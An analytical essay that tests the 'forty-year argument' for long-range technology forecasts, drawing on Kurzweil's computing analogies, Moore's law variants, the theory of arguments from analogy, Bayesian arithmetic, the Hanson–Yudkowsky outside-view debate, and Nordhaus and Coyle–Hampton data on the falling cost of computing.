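# Judging long-range technology forecasts by the past forty years of change

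## The argument from forty years of change

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines will do, what they will cost and how people will use them. Firms and governments routinely forecast a year or two ahead. Long-range forecasts, which look ten or more years ahead, are harder to defend because nobody can check them soon and the bolder ones strike many people as absurd. Their defenders' standard reply is that nobody forty years ago could have imagined today's computers, so the fact that a forecast sounds absurd now is little reason to reject it.

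This reply is the forty-year argument, and it has three steps:

1. Computing changed enormously in the past forty years.
2. People at the start of those forty years would have found the outcome incredible.
3. So finding a forecast incredible is weak ground for rejecting it.

One difficulty with the argument is that the evidence in its first step is nearly always about computers, while the forecasts people defend with it are often about energy or medicine. Another is that the second step is a psychological claim about what people can and cannot imagine, and those who use the argument rarely offer evidence for that claim.

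### Kurzweil's car

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made this argument in *Turing's Prophecy* (2001), the text of a talk from June 1995. He said that computer memory was about 16,000 times more powerful for the same unit cost than it had been 20 years before, and about 100 million times more powerful than in 1948, the year of his birth. He added that if the car industry had done as well over those 47 years, a car would cost a hundredth of a cent and go faster than light.

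Kurzweil is talking about price-performance, the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys. A gain in price-performance can go into a lower price or a better machine, but the full gain can't go into both. Cutting the price of a $10,000 car to a hundredth of a cent uses up a hundred-million-fold gain, so the car still goes 67 miles an hour. Getting it to the speed of light, about 670 million miles an hour, takes a further factor of ten million. Kurzweil could answer that processors became faster while memory became cheaper, and elsewhere in the talk he describes speed and memory as doubling together. But the number he applies to the car is for memory alone.

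The joke dates back to at least 1989. Hoizey (2004), in *If the automobile had followed the same development as the computer…*, reproduces a line from Robert X. Cringely's InfoWorld column of that year, in which a Rolls-Royce that had developed like the computer would cost $100, get a million miles per gallon and explode once a year with everyone inside. The computer scientist Ed Lazowska, in *Grasping the extent of progress*, applies thirty years of progress to a car and gets one that costs $200, is the size of a toaster and does 100,000 miles per hour. Cringely's version is probably the most instructive, because the explosion reflects something computers were still bad at.

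All of these versions depend on the fact that cars did not do this. Only one of the two industries advanced rapidly over the same decades, so anyone with a forecast about another technology has to decide which of the two it resembles.

### Doubling over forty years

Numbers as large as Kurzweil's come from exponential growth, in which a quantity grows by a constant percentage per period and so doubles at regular intervals. Something that doubles every two years doubles twenty times in forty years, and 2²⁰ is a little over one million. Most of the growth comes late. After twenty years, the quantity is about a thousand times its starting value, which is only about a tenth of one percent of its final value. The result is also very sensitive to the doubling time. Over forty years, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows by a factor of about 107 million, while one that doubles every ten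 years grows by a factor of 16.

Kurzweil explains this with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first 32 squares take about 4 billion grains, which the emperor can still supply. The whole board takes 18 million trillion. Kurzweil counted about 32 doublings in computer performance between the relay machines of the early 1940s and 1995, which put his audience at the middle of the board.

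Forecasting from such a record means extrapolating, or continuing a measured trend past the last data point. For computers the usual trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. People quote it in several versions. In his 1965 paper, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore thought that economics might dictate as many as 65,000 components on a single chip by 1975. That amounted to a doubling every 12 months, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and in 1975 Moore slowed the future rate to a doubling every two years. Mollick (2006) describes another version, common in technical and popular writing, in which chip performance doubles every 18 months. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s foundation stone* (2015) traces that figure to Dave House, then at Intel, and quotes Moore's denial, "I never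 said 18 months." Kurzweil gives the opposite order of events, with Moore starting at 24 months and later shortening the period to 18.

Anyone who says that "Moore's law" supports a forecast should say which version they mean. Over forty years, doubling every 18 months gives a total increase about a hundred times larger than doubling every two years. The versions also differ in what they measure, and a count of components is not the same as performance, let alone performance per dollar.

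In *Expect exponential progress*, a 2008 essay in The Christian Science Monitor, Kurzweil later based the argument on four decades of change. He wrote that in 1965 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a computer that filled its own building, cost $11 million in 2008 money and served every student and professor. Four decades later, the computer in a cellphone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in price-performance. He then forecast "another billionfold increase" over the next 25 years. That period is the forecast's horizon, the time between making a forecast and its target date, which here is 2033.

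A billionfold increase is about thirty doublings. Thirty doublings in four decades means one every 16 months, and thirty in 25 years means one every ten months. So Kurzweil expects the old trend to speed up, which requires a further premise. He argues that engineers use each generation of information technology to help build a better one. This may be right, but the story about the MIT computer does not establish it.

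### From computers to other technologies

The same essay goes on from cellphones to energy, disease and poverty. Kurzweil wrote that solar power was doubling every two years and at that rate could meet all the world's energy needs within 20 years. That would take ten doublings, or about thousandfold growth. He connects phones to solar panels by claiming that nanotechnology, which he expected to transform solar panels, is an information technology and so improves the way computers do. A reader who rejects that classification has no reason to think that the history of phones is relevant to solar panels.

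Forecasters would call this a dispute over the reference class, the set of past cases with which someone compares a new case. A couple planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by adding up the days for the plumbing, the tiling and the cupboards, which is called the inside view. The outside view judges a case by how its reference class turned out, so the couple would ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. This often gives a more realistic estimate, but only if the neighbours' kitchens are reasonably like the planned one.

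The forty-year argument is an odd outside-view argument because its reference class usually has only one member. A forecast of a thousandfold improvement in batteries looks ordinary if the class is "computing hardware since 1965", but it may not if the class is "technologies since 1965", which includes cars. Kurzweil does not group every technology with computers. In the 1995 talk he says that robotics makes only linear progress, gaining a fixed amount each year, so re-creating the human body will take longer than re-creating the mind.

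### Why a forecast sounds absurd

Calls to "think outside the box" are part of the second step of the argument. People who use the argument assume that a forecast seems absurd because listeners cannot picture what it describes and mistake their own difficulty for a flaw in the forecast. If they are right, the sense of absurdity is evidence of the listener's limited imagination and hardly any evidence about the forecast.

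In *The Failure of Imagination* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke distinguished failure of imagination from failure of nerve. The astronomer Simon Newcomb showed failure of nerve when he "proved" that flight was impossible, even though the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Clarke illustrated failure of imagination, in a Caltech magazine article on life in 2001, with a story about the chief engineer of the British post office, who told a parliamentary commission that the Americans might need the telephone but Britain had plenty of messenger boys. He also recalled people who thought the motor car would be of limited use even when it worked well, because there were no roads outside the cities. These sceptics understood the machines but judged their usefulness as if the rest of the world would stay the same.

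Kurzweil instead argues that people think in straight lines. In the 2008 essay, he points out that researchers had collected only 1 percent of the genome halfway through the Human Genome Project. The amount of data was doubling every year, and seven more doublings take 1 percent past 100, but a straight-line forecast would have made the project look hopeless. A forecaster can correct this mistake by redoing the arithmetic. Failing to see that the telephone will change how businesses and households live is much harder to correct, because that mistake doesn't come from a calculation.

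A forecast may also sound absurd because it is wrong and the listener knows something relevant. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) grants that people usually do well to judge a thing less probable the less it resembles what they expect. Most objects do not fall upward, though helium balloons rise. He argues that this habit fails over fifty years because the surface features of life change too much, and that forecasters would have done better to say "I don't know" than "Absurd!" But he adds that, to the best of anyone's knowledge, none of the twentieth century's surprises violated the conservation of energy. A conflict with a well-tested law is a much better reason for disbelief than strangeness alone.

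A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that calling a claim "absurd" can mean either that it seems implausible on the surface or that its probability is tiny, say below one in a hundred. The commenter thought surface implausibility was some evidence against a long-range forecast, but never enough by itself to make its probability tiny. That seems the most defensible reading of step three. It gives apparent absurdity a small weight, while careless versions of the argument give it none.

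"I cannot imagine it" deserves little weight, but how little depends on how hard the person has tried. A commenter on the economist Robin Hanson's post *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* called it an argument by failed search. Someone who has emptied every drawer looking for the keys has learned much more about where they are than someone who has only glanced round the room. An engineer who has spent years on a problem and sees no route to a solution is closer to the person who emptied the drawers.

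The second step may also be historically false. Moore's 1965 paper, published the same year as Kurzweil's MIT computer, lists home computers, automatic controls for cars and personal portable communications equipment among the wonders that integrated circuits would bring. So at least one person at the start of the forty years did not find the outcome incredible, at least in outline. The step therefore has to make a weaker claim, perhaps that most people would have found the outcome incredible, or that the scale of the change would have seemed so.

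### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from the argument, and they tend to slide between them.

The most modest conclusion is that large change is possible, so a forecast can't be rejected just because it sounds strange. The three steps support this much, and Yudkowsky stops at about this point when he says that his argument "doesn't mean that anything can happen."

The bolder conclusion that large change is likely also requires the premise that the next forty years will match or exceed the last forty in the technology at issue. Clarke offered such a premise in the Caltech article, where he wrote that the pace of technology doubles every ten years, so that 2001 was as far off as the 1890s. Taken literally, this implies far more change than he inferred. Each decade would bring as much change as all of earlier history, and no past date would be remote enough for the comparison,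 so it is unclear what Clarke was measuring.

The boldest conclusion is that this particular forecast is likely to come true, and the argument provides very little support for it. Suppose there are a hundred startling forecasts for 2066, each with a 3 percent chance of coming true, independent of the others. The chance that at least one comes true is about 95 percent. Something that now seems incredible will therefore almost certainly happen by 2066, even though any particular forecast on the list is almost certainly wrong.

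Kurzweil makes specific forecasts in the 1995 talk, much of which he tells as if looking back from 2030. He estimates the human brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection. He then uses Moore's law to predict that a personal computer will reach that capacity in 2020. He expects a complete scan of the brain's wiring around 2030, and assumes that capacity plus a scan yields human levels of intelligence. Extrapolation supplies the date for the hardware, but the estimate of the brain's capacity, the scan and the final assumption each need their own evidence.

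Clarke's remarks on BBC television in 1964 nearly treat the three conclusions as one. Kevin Kelly, in *The Futurist’s Dilemma*, condenses them into a rule: "Any believable prediction will be wrong. Any correct prediction will be unbelievable." In the same broadcast, Clarke forecast that people would be able to call a man without knowing where on Earth he was, and that they would no longer commute in cities. Kelly counts the first forecast as right and the second as wrong. Both seemed unbelievable in 1964, so a viewer who accepted Clarke's rule still couldn't have told which would prove right.

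### What could test each step

Researchers need long series of data on prices and performance to measure whether computing changed enormously and whether other technologies kept up. They can test extrapolation itself with a backtest, in which they apply the method to old data as if the later data were unknown and then measure how far off its forecasts were.

It is harder to establish what people would have found incredible, because anyone who asks today already knows what happened. Forecasts written at the time, including Moore's list, are better evidence. Laboratory experiments can investigate the mechanism by asking people to invent something new and seeing how closely they keep to what they already know.

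A list of laughable forecasts that came true cannot show whether incredulity is a weak reason to reject a forecast. One of Yudkowsky's commenters objected that the absurd things that actually happened are a "highly self-selected sample", and that the fair comparison is with all the forecasts people made in, say, 1900. A proper test takes a whole set of old forecasts, including those that sounded absurd and failed, and scores each against what had happened by its date.

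## What the argument can and cannot prove

The forty-year argument is an argument from analogy. People who argue this way start with two things that are alike in some respects and infer that a further feature of one also belongs to the other. Philosophers call the better-known case the source and the case in question the target. In Kurzweil's 2008 essay, the source is four decades of computing, and one of the targets is solar power.

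### When an analogy carries over

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out arguments by analogy in two columns, one for each thing compared. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, about whether there are humans on the Moon. The known similarities, such as Earth and the Moon both being spherical, make up the positive analogy, and the known differences, such as the Moon's lack of an atmosphere, make up the negative analogy. The row for humans lists them under Earth and has a question mark under the Moon.

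Counting the rows does not answer the question, because some similarities are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as" among swans is similar to "is congruent with" among line segments, because in both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so.

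Hesse set three requirements for an argument from analogy. The source and target must share observable properties. In the source, those properties must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. The known differences between source and target must not include anything essential to that connection. An inference from Earth to human life on the Moon fails the third requirement, because humans need air and the Moon has none.

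Her requirements are probably too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, such as the colour of its light and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he proposed an experiment to see whether it attracted lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, but his argument was still good.

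Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, proposed a looser standard, that a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that is capable of generalization. This gives two conditions:

- **Prior association:** in the source, there is a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature the argument carries over. The connection can be causal, but it can also be statistical or even a mathematical proof.
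- **Potential for generalization:** there is reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference blocks it.

The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general scheme can separate good analogies from bad ones. He thinks each analogy has to rest on particular facts about the two cases. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees that no universal rule exists but defends his own conditions for judging analogies as guidance. He imagines an enthusiastic advocate presenting an analogy to a polite, moderately sceptical critic. If the advocate says that batteries will improve a thousandfold because computers did, the critic can ask what made computers improve and whether batteries have anything similar.

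### What drove computing

Computers improved largely because their components shrank and their market grew. A transistor is a switch, and a small switch can represent "on" or "off" as well as a large one. Shrinking it saves material and leaves room for more switches on the same chip. Growing chip sales paid for the research and factories behind the next generation. The forty-year argument depends on this prior association, which people who use the argument often leave out.

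Hesse's columns show how much of this carries over to solar panels.

| Computing hardware | Solar panels | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers make chips mostly from silicon | Manufacturers make panels mostly from silicon | Positive |
| Growing sales pay for better factories | Growing sales pay for better factories | Positive |
| A smaller switch does the same job | A smaller panel collects less sunlight | Negative |
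| Price-performance rose a billionfold in four decades | ? | The feature in question |

Silicon is the most visible similarity, but it is probably the least useful one, and the market matters more. If an advocate claims only that panels will become much cheaper as sales grow, the argument depends on how sales affect factories and how factories affect costs. The difference in the third row doesn't undermine that argument.

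A billionfold gain is harder to expect from solar power, because computing's gain depended on shrinking components. A panel that already turns a fifth of the sunlight falling on it into electricity can increase its output per square metre at most fivefold. The rest of the gain would have to come from lower prices, but glass, frames and installation would still cost money. Kurzweil classes solar power as an information technology, but the amount of sunlight reaching a panel still limits its output.

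So the same two columns support one forecast about solar panels and undermine another. This is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Hesse's third requirement, which involves judging whether a difference is essential without first establishing what the argument is meant to prove.

The argument applies better to some parts of medicine than to others. Some gene-sequencing machines read many short fragments of DNA side by side on one surface. Packing the fragments more tightly is a fairly close counterpart to shrinking components, because it lets a single run read more of them. Clinical trials have no such counterpart, because finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Faster sequencing may help researchers find more drugs to test, but it doesn't shorten the trials.

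Even a forecast about computers needs this check, because the next forty years will differ from the last forty. Engineers cannot make a transistor smaller than an atom, so at some point further progress has to come from something other than shrinking transistors. A forecaster can't tell from the historical record alone whether engineers will find an alternative.

### Listeners then and now

The argument compares people's reactions to forecasts as well as the technologies. Someone in 1965 would have found a description of a modern cellphone absurd, and the cellphone arrived anyway. Someone today might find a forecast for 2066 equally absurd, but the cellphone's arrival does not prove that this forecast will also come true.

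That conclusion fails Bartha's first condition, because nothing connects sounding absurd with coming true. Cellphones arrived because engineers learned to build them and customers bought them. People's disbelief in 1965 did not help bring this about, so disbelief in today's forecast does not support it.

The argument is stronger if it concludes only that disbelief is weak evidence against the forecast. This conclusion is plausible because people in 1965 would have disbelieved out of ignorance of how chips would develop, and people today may know just as little about the technology of 2066. It is much less likely to hold for listeners who know the technology, such as a battery chemist who can name the reaction that sets the limit.

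### Worth investigating or probable

Calling a conclusion "plausible" can mean that it has some degree of probability or that it deserves investigation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends keeping the two meanings apart. Many good analogies in science show only that a conclusion deserves investigation. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound made the tails of mice curve into an S, which researchers had seen only with morphine. He conjectured that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects. The similarity was a good reason to run tests, but only the tests could show that the compound relieved pain.

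The most modest conclusion of the forty-year argument is hard to fault, but a great many forecasts would pass the same test. Philosophers had similar reactions to Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might be inhabited, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and several have moons. Susan Stebbing found his argument "suggestive" because it claimed so little. John Stuart Mill rejected it because people knew so little about the planets that a few similarities could hardly count.

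Bayesian reasoning also gives a reason to doubt that the argument can make a forecast more probable. Bayesians represent their confidence as a probability and revise it when they learn something new. Nearly everyone who hears the forty-year argument already knows that computers have improved enormously, so under the standard rule, a reminder shouldn't change their probability. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested that analogies contribute earlier, by showing that a hypothesis deserves a starting probability high enough to make it worth testing.

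One exception is someone who didn't know how quickly memory became cheaper. That person learns something from Kurzweil's figures and might reasonably raise their estimate for other technologies that depend on shrinking components.

### An illustration with numbers

A made-up example shows how much the argument can achieve. Suppose that 20 percent of radical forecasts come true. Of those that come true, 80 percent sounded absurd beforehand. Of those that fail, 95 percent did. For 100 forecasts, this gives:

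| | Sounded absurd | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came true | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Failed | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

Someone who knows only that a forecast is radical should give it a 20 percent chance. If they then learn that it sounds absurd, they should look only at the 92 forecasts in that column, of which 16 came true. In symbols:

P(true | absurd) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.16 / 0.92 ≈ 0.17

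Sounding absurd lowers the forecast's probability only slightly, from 20 percent to about 17 percent, because nearly all radical forecasts sound absurd whether or not they come true.

People who dismiss a forecast because it sounds absurd must be assuming different numbers. Suppose they think that only 20 percent of successful forecasts sounded absurd. Then 4 successes and 76 failures sounded absurd, and the chance that an absurd-sounding forecast succeeds falls to 5 percent. The history of computing suggests that 20 percent is too low, at least for computers. Replacing it with 80 percent raises the chance back to 17 percent, a substantial gain.

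But this reasoning can hardly raise a forecast's probability above the initial 20 percent. Even if every successful forecast had sounded absurd, as Clarke's rule implies, only 20 of the 96 absurd forecasts would have come true, or about 21 percent. Absurdity would be evidence for a forecast only if successful forecasts sounded absurd more often than failed ones, and strong evidence only if they did so much more often.

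The result also depends mostly on the starting probability. If only 1 percent of radical forecasts came true, an absurd-sounding one would have about a 0.8 percent chance of coming true. The forty-year argument doesn't help a forecaster choose between starting probabilities of 1 percent and 20 percent. That choice requires evidence about the technology itself or a record of how similar forecasts turned out.

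### Choosing the technology, the measure and the starting year

Mill thought that if two things agreed in nine of ten known properties, they would share any further property with a probability of 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that there is no agreed way to count properties, and that the known ones aren't a random sample, because an advocate will stress similarities and a critic will stress differences. People who argue from the history of technology can likewise choose the technology, the measure of progress and the starting year.

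The starting year alone can change a forecast a great deal. By Kurzweil's 1995 figures, memory per dollar improved 16,000-fold over 20 years and about 100-million-fold over 47. If the 20-year rate continues for another forty years, memory per dollar improves 256-million-fold, about forty times the 6.4-million-fold improvement that the 47-year rate would give.

The choice of measure can even determine whether a forecaster finds progress or stagnation. Between 1903 and 1969, people went from the Wright brothers' first powered flight to walking on the Moon. Since 1969, the cruising speed of ordinary airliners has barely increased, but the cost of flying has fallen quite a lot. All three descriptions are accurate, so a debater can pick whichever one suits the forecast. A forecaster can guard against this by fixing the measure and the period before looking at the data, or by trying several and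 reporting how much the results differ.

Sceptics who ask "where are the flying cars?" use the forty-year argument in reverse. They take one startling forecast that failed and conclude that another will fail too. Their argument has the same fault, because they haven't identified what stopped flying cars or shown that the new technology faces the same obstacle.

The example also depends on the choice of measure. Inventors had flown working prototypes by the 1950s, so the forecast was right about capability (what the technology can do) but wrong about adoption (how widely people use it). A sceptic could repair the argument by naming a cause, perhaps that flying cars were noisy and expensive and few drivers knew how to fly. Those problems would be relevant to a forecast about personal helicopters but would have little bearing on one about vaccines.

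### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

An outside view is supposed to reduce this freedom by making forecasters look at a whole class of cases. Robin Hanson and the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years about whether this works for unprecedented technologies. Their main example was a forecast that machines would improve their own design and so become far more capable.

They agreed that the outside view works for everyday plans. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked, they said they had finished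 earlier essays one day before the deadline too, so they already had the information for a good forecast.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how far this result extends. Yudkowsky (2005) argued on a mailing list, in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of the same die. He thought no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of advanced AI. He said people who called their analogies outside views tended to choose them after deciding on the answer. Hanson objected that the article they were discussing set no such requirement for the data.

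Hanson later offered his own reference class, the rare occasions when growth itself became much faster. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he pointed to the arrival of farming and of industry and concluded that another such jump could lie ahead. He also remarked that most innovations, including writing and computers, happen within an era of growth and do not change its basic rate. This is awkward for the forty-year argument, because the computer revolution is not one of the jumps in Hanson's class.

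Yudkowsky listed the doubling times behind Hanson's projection. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Yudkowsky says Hanson used these figures to project a next era in which the economy doubles every one to two weeks.

The three jumps on this list were speed-ups of roughly 150, 270 and 57 times. Dividing 15 years by these numbers gives doubling times between three weeks and a little over three months, so Hanson must have extended the series in some other way. People who agree on the reference class still have to decide how to derive a forecast from it.

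Yudkowsky complained more broadly that anyone could pick a different reference class. A commenter called taw had put the same AI forecast in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, and gave that class a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky said he could put it in a class with the origin of life and the start of human design, which would suggest that ordinary forecasts are far too cautious. He called this exchange "reference class tennis" and argued that, whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that the right class had been obvious.

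In his view, the shopping and essay results are reliable because the past cases are as similar to the new case as they are to each other. Farming, industry and a machine that redesigns itself are not similar in this way, so the success of the outside view with essays gives no reason to trust it for them.

Hanson's best reply is that an outside view restrains wishful thinking. People who focus on the details of a case usually find reasons to think it exceptional, as investors did when they decided that the old rules didn't apply to dotcom companies. Detailed reasoning also lets people show off what they know, which makes it hard to give up even after a warning.

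Hanson also denied that he was trying to end the discussion, and Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't. Hanson saw the inside and outside views as lying on a continuum. Outside views use abstractions close to widely known surface features, while inside views use more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. He thought he and Yudkowsky should openly compare their abstractions, including how well each had served other people in the past. In a comment on another of Yudkowsky's posts, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, Hanson added that a similarity may look superficial only to someone who doesn't know the theory that explains it.

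But the argument doesn't establish which reference class to use. In a discussion of how aliens would treat humans, Hanson thought the obvious reference class was past contacts between peoples. A commenter asked why nobody should instead extrapolate from the growing peacefulness of such contacts as technology advanced, which would predict very peaceful aliens. Both forecasts use the same history, so any reason for preferring one is an inside view.

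Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes and settle for weak, vague predictions. He called this the "weak inside view", also the title of one of his essays in the collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. He distrusted forecasts that continue a surface pattern after its underlying causes have changed, such as one that applies the growth rate of chips to solar panels.

Causal reasoning can succeed where trends are useless. No one could have predicted the atomic bomb from the record of improvements in conventional explosives. A physicist could calculate how much energy splitting a uranium nucleus would release by comparing its mass with the masses of the lighter nuclei it could split into. But the calculation would not have given the date of the first bomb, or shown that anyone could build one.

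It can also mislead. Yudkowsky compared expecting a neural network to think with expecting a computer built in the shape of a little person to walk. A later commenter wrote that the passage "has aged poorly", since neural networks became the basis of the most capable AI systems. This somewhat supports Hanson's warning about similarities that only look superficial, though the networks' resemblance to brains may have little to do with why they succeeded.

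Yudkowsky is more persuasive about the forty-year argument. Its usual reference class has one member, so we can't assume it is as reliable as outside views have been with essays and shopping. Hanson's warning still applies to anyone who responds with a detailed story about why their own technology will be the exception. Another commenter on *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* saw little justification for an outside view of rare, complicated events, and none for an inside view. That may be right for some forecasts, and in those cases the honest response is to give a wide range of outcomes.

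Yudkowsky suggested listing the underlying events without their labels and asking how much they imply about the new case. For Kurzweil's solar forecast, the list would include engineers making switches smaller and customers buying more of them each year. Without the label "information technology," the forecaster would have to find out what limits the cost and output of a solar panel.

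## How fast computing changed, and how other technologies compare

The forty-year argument begins with the claim that computing changed enormously. This is fairly easy to check, because people have timed and priced calculating machines for more than a century. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) compared the performance and price of 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computers of 2006, with those of a clerk doing sums by hand.

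### From clerks to personal computers

These devices did very different jobs. Nearly all commercial calculators before the Second World War could only add, whereas the tests for a PC in 2006 included chess and fluid dynamics. Nordhaus therefore used different measures for different periods and joined them into one scale. His unit is a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. Up to about 1944, he mostly measured how fast a machine could add. From then until about 1975, he used a formula that also includes memory, the length of the numbers the machine handles and the time it takes to move data in and out. For later machines he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run on many computers.

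Machines rated in both instructions per second and clerks let us convert between the two scales. Engineers conventionally rate the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, at one million instructions per second, and Nordhaus estimates that its computing power equals that of about 150 million clerks.

Large errors could build up in a chained index like this over a trillionfold change, so Nordhaus also checked it directly. Ray Fair, who did the calculations for him, had a PC perform a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds. By that test, the PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a clerk, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index. The two figures are close, although adding and multiplying can't show whether the index is right about everything else a computer does.

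Between 1850 and 2006, computing power rose about 2 trillion-fold. The cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion after inflation, and by 73 trillion relative to wages. Nearly all of this happened after 1945. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were only about ten times as powerful as a skilled clerk, and Nordhaus thinks progress up to then was about as fast as in the rest of the economy. When he searched statistically for the year the trend changed, the best fit was 1944.

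Even within computing, the past forty years can be a poor guide to what comes next. Someone in 1940 who looked back over forty years of calculating machines would have seen modest progress and had no reason to expect anything else, but within a decade they would have been very wrong. Fast progress can also slow down, so a forecast based on forty fast years is no safer.

Nordhaus warns that estimates for machines before 1945 differ by as much as a factor of three. His index also leaves out software, networks and portability. He suspects the index understates progress, because no machine of a century ago could have done many of today's tasks at any price.

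### The slowdown after 2005

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the record to 2022, using benchmark scores and prices for two kinds of chip. The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in most computers. The graphics processing unit (GPU) does many simple calculations at once, which suits video games and, since about 2010, machine learning.

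Both papers give logarithmic growth rates, which look quite different from ordinary percentages when growth is fast. The table converts them.

| Hardware and period | Annual fall in cost of computing | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, 1945–55 (Nordhaus) | 36% | 18 months |
| Computers, 1955–65 (Nordhaus) | 35% | 20 months |
| Computers, 1965–75 (Nordhaus) | 30% | 23 months |
| Computers, 1975–85 (Nordhaus) | 19% | 39 months |
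| Computers, 1985–95 (Nordhaus) | 52% | 11 months |
| Computers, 1995–2006 (Nordhaus) | 46% | 14 months |
| CPUs, 2005–15 (Coyle and Hampton) | 19% | 40 months |
| CPUs, 2015–22 (Coyle and Hampton) | 3% | 21 years |
| GPUs, 2006–15 (Coyle and Hampton) | 28% | 25 months |
| GPUs, 2015–22 (Coyle and Hampton) | 17% | 44 months |

The prices of whole computers and of single chips can change at different rates, so the first six rows are not strictly comparable with the rest. But the slowdown is too large for that difference alone to explain. Until about 2004, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers could fit more of them on a chip and run them faster without overheating it. When this relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down, clock speeds stalled. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead, which speeds up only work that a program can split among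 them.

The 3 percent figure probably understates how fast CPUs improved. It averages four benchmarks, and after 2015 the cost of computing rose on one of them and fell by 5 to 11 percent a year on the other three. The chip shortages after 2020 also kept prices up.

In 2008, Kurzweil forecast another billionfold gain in 25 years, which needs a doubling every ten months. That pace would have given a gain of more than 100,000-fold over the 14 years to 2022. Even the old pace of his MIT example, a doubling every 16 months, would have given about 1,400-fold. At the rates Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs, which improved faster than the other type of chip, the gain was about 37-fold. AI chips also do less work per calculation by using shorter, less precise numbers, but that closes only a small part of the gap.

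### A 1985 supercomputer, a phone and a 2025 supercomputer

People often illustrate forty years of progress by saying that a phone now outperforms an old supercomputer. The Cray-2, among the fastest computers in the world when it came out in 1985, cost about $16 million, or about $48 million in 2025 dollars. The table compares it with a high-end phone and El Capitan, a US government machine that topped the public ranking of supercomputers in 2025. All figures are approximate.

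| | Cray-2 (1985) | Phone (2025) | El Capitan (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second | 1.9 billion | 2 trillion | 1.7 quintillion |
| Price in 2025 dollars | $48 million | $1,000 | $600 million |
| Power use | 200,000 watts | 5 watts | 30 million watts |
| Calculations per second per dollar | 40 | 2 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Calculations per second per watt | 9,500 | 400 billion | 57 billion |

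The phone is only about a thousand times faster than the Cray, but it is also about 48,000 times cheaper. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 50-million-fold gain in price-performance. That is between 25 and 26 doublings in forty years, or one every 19 months. By the same method, the phone does about 40 million times as many calculations per watt.

This comparison slightly overstates the phone's speed relative to the Cray's. The Cray's figure is for arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, while the phone's is for 32-bit numbers, which are easier to compute with. A phone also gets hot and slows down after a few minutes at full speed.

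El Capitan uses 64-bit numbers, like the Cray, and is about 900 million times faster. It also cost about 12 times as much, so price-performance improved by a factor of about 70 million, close to the phone's gain. Cheaper computing accounts for about 26 of the nearly 30 doublings in speed between the two supercomputers, and greater spending accounts for the other three or four. Electricity use rose by a factor of 150, even more than spending.

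Greater spending has not prevented a slowdown either. Nordhaus reports that the top supercomputer's speed grew by 87 percent a year between 1993 and 2006. It grew by a little under 60 percent a year from the top machine of 2006 to El Capitan.

Coyle and Hampton note that the computing needed to train the largest AI systems has been rising at an accelerating pace, even though the price of a calculation has been falling more slowly. The difference has to come from people buying more chips and running them for longer, which is often overlooked when the size of these systems is cited as evidence of progress in hardware. Spending can keep doubling for some years, but the size of the economy eventually limits it. The price of a calculation can keep falling without reaching that limit.

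### More researchers for every doubling

Moore's law has also depended on greater spending on research. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, argued that the law described chips so well partly because the industry had adopted it as a road map and spent vast sums to meet it.

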